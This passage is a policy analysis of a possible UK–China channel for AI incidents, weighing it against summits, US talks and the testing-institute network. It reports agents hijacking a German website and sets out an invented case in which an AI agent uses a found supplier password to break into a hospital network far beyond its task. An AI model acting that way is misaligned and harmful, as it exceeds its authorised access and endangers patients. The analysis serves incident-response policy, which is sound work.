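The 1963 test ban worked without inspectors because a nuclear explosion in the air scatters fallout that other countries can detect. The negotiators left out the tests they could not detect. A company can train a dangerous model without anyone outside noticing, so an AI agreement built the same way would leave out most of what happens inside laboratories. It would cover only events that a foreign victim would notice, such as an attack on its networks.

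Inspectors under the Non-Proliferation Treaty track uranium and plutonium, which are scarce and hard to make. Inspectors could also count advanced chips, though imperfectly, but they could not count the copies of a model. The treaty also began with only five nuclear powers, whereas thousands of people have already downloaded open-weight models.

The hotline and the naval agreements relied on governments controlling their own forces. A Soviet captain who steered too close to an American ship answered to an admiral, and the admiral's colleagues had to explain the captain's conduct at the next review. American AI companies own their models and do not answer to their government in this way. A leader using the hotline could also be expected to know roughly what his own forces were doing, while the operators of a runaway AI agent may not know what it has done.

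Biological research is a better match for AI, since the same equipment can serve peaceful and military purposes and much of it belongs to companies. The Pfizer episode is a warning of how American developers might react to Chinese visitors. But Kelly's team could walk into a building and see a test chamber that should not have been there, whereas a visitor to a data centre could not tell what the computers were used for by looking at them.

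Cyber theft is the closest parallel to AI, because it is hard to see and governments can deny it. But the 2015 pledges concerned deliberate acts. Xi could tell his officers to stop stealing trade secrets, whether or not he did. Such a promise doesn't help when an AI agent escapes by accident. For that, the useful commitments would be to report the escape quickly and help shut the agent down.

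## Could a UK channel and a summit run side by side?

A summit could adopt a promise to report runaway AI agents quickly, but only people who are in touch all year could keep it. That is the simplest reason for Britain to want both a summit and a separate channel with China. Supporters of the channel expect it to do work that a summit can't. People who put the summit first fear that the channel would use up officials' time, annoy allies and give Beijing an excuse to take the summit less seriously. The two sides disagree mostly about how China and Britain's allies would behave, and there is only a little evidence to test their predictions against.

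### What a channel could do for a summit

Leaders at a summit rarely write anything themselves, so officials have to agree on the wording beforehand. Officials failed to do this before the 2025 Paris summit, even among allies. Britain did not sign the declaration. In a reply to a peer, the British minister Twycross (2025) explained that Britain agreed with much of it but thought it lacked practical clarity on global governance. Britain did sign the summit's agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity.

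A British–Chinese channel would not have solved that problem, which was between London and Paris. But Britain will host the G20 in 2027, when Burnham wants members to agree on his Manchester compact, and he will need wording that both Washington and Beijing accept. One official described the approach to Politico as almost a "coalition of the willing", enikos.gr reports. One of the compact's four guardrails would have developers report incidents quickly, and the Chinese AI strategist Gong Ke already favours mandatory reporting. British officials could test wording on incident reporting in Beijing before showing it to the whole G20.

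The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the best evidence that private drafting can work, but its drafters were the two strongest powers. There is much less evidence that a British–Chinese channel can work. Britain and China promised in May 2025 to coordinate on global AI governance, but no summit text is publicly known to have resulted from that promise.

Delegates could also use a channel to say things they won't say in front of dozens of governments. Garfinkel and Heim expected people to avoid some subjects with Chinese representatives in the room, and Chinese officials presumably also have subjects they would rather not raise before an audience. The unpublished Cyber Dialogue gives some support for this, since its reported purposes include talking privately about deterrence.

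A British channel could also operate in the months between summits. Burnham has said that waiting for the G20 meeting in November 2027 would be too slow, according to *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A channel could start work within weeks of both governments agreeing to it.

### What it could do to one

The little evidence available suggests that a private channel with London would not lead Beijing to send junior officials to the summit. China sent a vice-minister to Bletchley in 2023, when it had no AI dialogue with any Western power, and the more senior vice-premier to Paris in February 2025, nine months after its talks with the Americans in Geneva. The risk is even lower at the G20, because leaders go there for many reasons besides AI.

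The danger of dividing allies is more serious. In 2023 an MP asked how inviting China to Bletchley might affect national security. The minister replied that Britain would protect its institutions, "align with partners" and engage where this served the national interest, according to Parallel Parliament. Those aims can conflict. On 8 September 2026 three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. If British officials had been comparing safety tests with one of those companies that week, they would have had to explain this to the American government.

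Duplication is already a problem. In June 2026 a minister listed Britain's forums for AI diplomacy as the summit series, the G7, the UN, partnerships with other countries' institutes and various bilateral programmes (House of Lords, *Artificial Intelligence: Global Governance* (2026)). Burnham has since added the G20, and in November he joined a call on AI chaired by Emmanuel Macron, the French president (UK government, *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026)). Another meeting on general AI governance would add to the duplication. An arrangement for incidents would overlap with little except the Cyber Dialogue, and Britain could combine the two.

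Political scientists who study overlapping institutions worry about forum shopping, in which a government takes each issue to whichever body is likely to give it the best result. They generally expect this to favour large states, which can afford to staff every meeting. China has shown preferences among these bodies. Ng and Chan's *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (2026) reports that in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called for a global effort on AI. The conference there backed the new Chinese-led World AI Cooperation Organization, according to MLex's *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026). When Beijing protested in November about British claims of Chinese hacking, it also called for new rules under the UN.

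A British channel with China would add little to a summit's decisions, because the two governments cannot write rules for anyone else. It would compete with the summit only if they began using it to bargain over what the summit should decide. Preparing texts is one of the channel's main benefits, but it is also the activity most likely to lead to such bargaining. Contact about incidents carries much less of that risk.

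### Choices in designing the channel

An agenda limited to incidents and published testing methods would be easier for Britain to defend at home and explain to allies than the broad agenda of the 2025 dialogue. Britain could keep the broad agenda, but that would let every other dispute into the talks. Beijing prefers a broad agenda, and Cooper seemed willing to accept one in June 2026, when, according to the Chinese government (2026), she offered to "promote institutional dialogue" and to cooperate on AI and several other subjects.

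British officials could build on an earlier security dialogue with China. In it, the two governments agreed to cooperate more on cyber incidents and emergencies, and to respond promptly to each other's requests for information or help with malicious activity. The Cyber Policy Portal, a database of national cyber policies, reproduces the text. The governments would need to extend this promise to accidents, because a runaway AI agent may have no malicious person behind it. The dialogue's communiqué, published by the UK government, also created a Track 2 (unofficial) dialogue on counter-terrorism alongside the official one, and the two sides could do the same for AI.

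Directors of departments chaired the 2025 dialogue, and that still looks like the right rank for running a channel. Leaders can speak when they need to, as Burnham and Xi did on 8 September (10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Xi of China* (2026)), but they cannot run a channel. Ministers can commit their governments, but they meet rarely and bring a long list of grievances. Sun Xiaobo, who chaired the 2025 dialogue for China, had become the foreign ministry's coordinator for AI affairs by July 2026, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026). Britain therefore has a counterpart who knows the subject and has met British officials before. The Americans were less fortunate at Geneva, where the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania took the lead instead of the agencies that usually negotiate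 on technical AI governance, as Geopolitechs points out.

Sun is still a diplomat, and an incident needs technical people. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, said one of the real questions about the US–China hotline was "who sits at each end". A duty officer at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) should probably sit at the British end, with an evaluator from the AI Security Institute on call. China's internet regulator sent officials to the 2025 dialogue and would be a natural counterpart. Each government should give the other its contacts' names and telephone numbers, and say what those people may confirm without asking a superior.

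The best timing depends on what the channel is for. A meeting the week before a summit would help settle wording, but the other governments would suspect a deal and have no time to change it. A meeting afterwards could put the summit's decisions into practice, but that is little use to Britain until the end of 2027. A fixed calendar avoids both problems. The two sides could discuss incidents early in 2027 and exchange draft language for the compact by the summer, leaving other G20 members several months to amend it. The 2015 cyber promises suggest that Britain does best when it follows an American agreement with Beijing. Such an agreement now exists in outline, but Britain could wait a long time for the details.

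Allies could have a veto, advance notice or no information. A veto would probably mean no channel, since one nervous government could block it. Secrecy is risky too, because the Cyber Dialogue leaked to Bloomberg before either government had announced it. Advance notice is better. Britain could tell the G7 and its closest intelligence partners the date, the subjects and the kind of material it plans to share, then send them a short summary afterwards. Early notice would also partly meet the kind of objection Japan raised in 2023. Britain should tell China about the summaries as well, or Chinese officials will reasonably regard them as a breach of confidence.

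The two British precedents differ in how much was made public. Neither government officially mentions the Cyber Dialogue, according to Heise's *IT Security*, but China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced the 2025 AI dialogue on the day it took place. Britain's cyber talks with the EU are a good model. The EU's diplomatic service published the subjects, which ranged from ransomware to crisis coordination, as well as who chaired for the EU and the plan to meet next in London (EEAS's *EU-UK*). A similar notice about talks with China would give Parliament something to question ministers about. The contents of incident reports should stay private, at least until engineers have fixed the weakness. Britain and China should also agree on one text in both languages, since Washington and Beijing used different names for the technology in their otherwise similar accounts of the September agreement.

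Relations will sour at some point. In August 2025, three months after the AI dialogue, Britain and 12 other countries linked three Chinese technology companies to hacking that had targeted governments, telecommunications, transport and military infrastructure around the world, according to the UK government. The Standard's *Beijing says UK cybersecurity report 'smears' China* reports that in November 2026 the NCSC judged that China "highly likely has the intent" to use AI against critical infrastructure. Britain could accept that meetings will stop after each such row, or ask for a written promise that the incident line will stay open when meetings stop.

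The written promise is worth having, but China's record with the Pentagon is a reason not to rely on it. With a weekly test message, London would find out before an emergency if the replies stopped, and the people at each end would be used to answering. Unofficial contacts could provide some backup. Peking University and RUSI held their cybersecurity dialogue in January 2026, only a month after Britain imposed sanctions on two Chinese companies.

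### American consent, and what is left for London

No known agreement requires Britain to ask Washington before talking to Beijing about AI. Britain held the 2025 dialogue and reportedly set up the Cyber Dialogue with no public sign that the US had given permission or protested. Trump would also find it awkward to object in principle while he holds his own AI talks with Xi.

Washington can still make things difficult for Britain. In June 2026 a minister told peers that the AI Security Institute was one of only a handful of organisations to examine Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release (House of Lords' *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026)). The White House has shown that it can interrupt that access. A week after the minister's statement, another peer asked how Britain would secure reliable access now that the United States was restricting foreigners'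 use of some advanced models. The minister answered by describing investment in British AI, which may help in time but doesn't replace early access to American models. Burnham has a second reason to avoid a quarrel with Washington, because he needs American agreement to his compact.

So Britain needs American permission to share American material and would be wise to give Washington notice of everything else. Asking permission for the channel itself would be a mistake, because it would invite a refusal, and Chinese officials would then see little point in talking to London separately.

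The US–China dialogue leaves Britain a smaller role than it would have had in 2024, but it still leaves one. Bessent said in September that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, presumably that of the United States and China. The Korea Times' *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety talks* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 a swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked a German website and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents. That incident seems unlikely to have triggered a call between Washington and Beijing, and neither government has promised to tell Germany if something similar happens again.

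The same report describes an American proposal for the two countries' laboratories to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. That could prevent some attacks on British targets, but it would give British officials no right to hear about them. London's most useful contribution may therefore be to propose the missing rule for third countries, which is that a government that learns of a serious incident warns any country it affects. Britain could agree on this with China first and then offer it to the G20 as part of the compact. The request is modest, and most G20 members would benefit from it.

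If Washington and Beijing publish their terms, Britain should adopt the same form of notice and the same definitions. A Chinese duty officer would then have only one procedure to learn, and London and Washington would be less likely to send reports that seem to contradict each other.

### The network of testing institutes

Technical staff in different countries already have their own forum. It began in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China was not among them. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In the House of Lords' *Artificial Intelligence: UK Preparedness* (2026), Lord Leong, a minister, described Britain's fellow members in January as "like-minded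 partners", which suggests that China had still not joined.

The case for admitting China to the network is that measurement is less political than governance, and that Chinese laboratories publish models every member has reason to test. The objection is that members learn from one another partly because some of them have seen unreleased models, and they would be more guarded with Chinese colleagues present. Washington would probably object too. China could instead join particular exercises on open-weight models, which would put no secrets at risk. Or the British institute could compare published tests directly with Shanghai AI Lab, without changing the network's membership.

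Technical contact of this kind could not replace a diplomatic channel. An evaluator in Shanghai can explain why two laboratories got different results from the same test, but cannot order a data centre to disconnect a server or promise anything on Beijing's behalf. The China AI Safety and Development Association has no regulatory powers, and in Britain the NCSC is the body that helps a hospital under cyberattack. Technical contact can provide people who know each other and use terms in the same way. That would be valuable in the first hours of an emergency, provided their governments had already authorised them to speak.

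### A hypothetical case: an AI agent in a hospital network

The following events are invented. At 2 a.m. on a Saturday, staff at a British hospital find that they cannot open patient records. A program is trying passwords and rewriting its own tools faster than a person could, and its traffic comes from a server in China. A small Chinese company had told an AI agent to look for security flaws in the company's own products. The agent found a password belonging to a supplier that the hospital also uses, and continued into the hospital's systems. The company's engineers are away for the weekend.

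British officials know only that the traffic comes from a Chinese address, which criminals elsewhere could be using as a relay. Because the NCSC has warned about China and critical infrastructure, they will consider whether this is a deliberate attack. The Chinese government probably knows even less. China's binding rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, as Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express, and this company uses its agent only for its own work. The hospital calls the NCSC at once, although British data protection law generally allows up to 72 hours to report a breach to the privacy regulator.

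The table assumes that each arrangement works reasonably well.

| | Summit alone | British–Chinese channel | US–China channel, with Washington informing Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 6 hours | The NCSC sees a Chinese address but has no agreed contact in Beijing | The NCSC sends Beijing the address and times, and asks whether this is an accident | London gives Washington the same facts and asks it to call Beijing |
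| 6 to 24 hours | The British embassy hands a note to the foreign ministry | Chinese technical staff trace the server and disconnect it | American officials decide whether a British hospital meets their threshold, then send a notice |
| 24 to 72 hours | The note may reach a regulator; British newspapers blame China | Beijing reports an accident at a private company, and London asks for the records | Beijing disconnects the server and replies to Washington, which briefs London |
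| Who may pass information on | London may share its own evidence with anyone | London may share its own evidence, but needs Beijing's agreement to share the reply | Washington needs Beijing's agreement to brief London, and London needs Washington's to go further |
| Most likely failure | Nobody with the power to act hears in time | Beijing does not answer, or London does not believe the answer | The case misses the threshold or gets stuck between capitals |

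A summit could help here, although it would not stop the agent on Saturday. If its members had already promised to help one another with runaway agents, the ambassador could cite that promise when asking for a quick reply. Members could also share the lessons at the next summit, which would matter to every other hospital that uses the same supplier.

The direct channel is the fastest, and its main weakness is trust. According to The Straits Times, the researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that it was unclear how Washington or Beijing would assure the other, in a case like this, that no deliberate attack was under way. London would have the same difficulty, because a government that had ordered an attack would also call it an accident. British engineers could check whether the traffic stopped when Beijing claimed to have disconnected the server. If it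 did, that would show that Chinese officials could reach the machine, but not that they had nothing to do with the attack. The company's records would help, although an agent can falsify them. The channel could also fail if the best evidence came from an American agency and London had to wait for permission to use it.

One advantage of going through Washington is that American officials might already have the answer if the agent had also attacked American hospitals. Otherwise, every follow-up question has to go through two governments, and Chinese officials may wonder why the Americans are so interested in a British hospital. A tariff dispute between the US and China could close the line even if it had nothing to do with Britain. Washington might also withhold what it learned about a weakness in the model, to protect a source or because American companies use the same model.

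Britain could combine the two by writing directly to Beijing and sending Washington a copy, leaving any intelligence shared by other countries out of Beijing's version. It would still have to decide, probably by Saturday evening, whether to say publicly where the traffic came from. Without a reply from Beijing, ministers would have to choose between accusing China too early and appearing to hide something from the hospital's patients.
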